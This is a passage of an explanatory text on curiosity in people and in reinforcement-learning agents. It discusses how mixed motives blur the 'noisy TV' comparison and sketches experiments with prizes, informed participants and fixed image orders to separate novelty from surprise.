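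Mixed motives also weaken the contrast between people and machines. A person watching random images may also want money, lunch or a rest, and any of these desires can make them stop watching. An agent trained only on a curiosity bonus has no other reward to leave for. When a person leaves a noisy TV and the agent stays, the difference may come from the person's other desires rather than from what they are curious about.

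Researchers could separate some of these motives by changing what people know. They could repeat the experiment with a 4-franc prize for everyone and tell half of the participants that the 50 images come up at random and hide no prize. If the informed half returned to the images as often as the others, the search for a hidden pattern would be a poor explanation of their visits. Another group could see the images in a fixed order. Once people had learned the order, each image would still be relatively rare but no longer surprising, so researchers could tell from their visits whether novelty or surprise kept them coming back.
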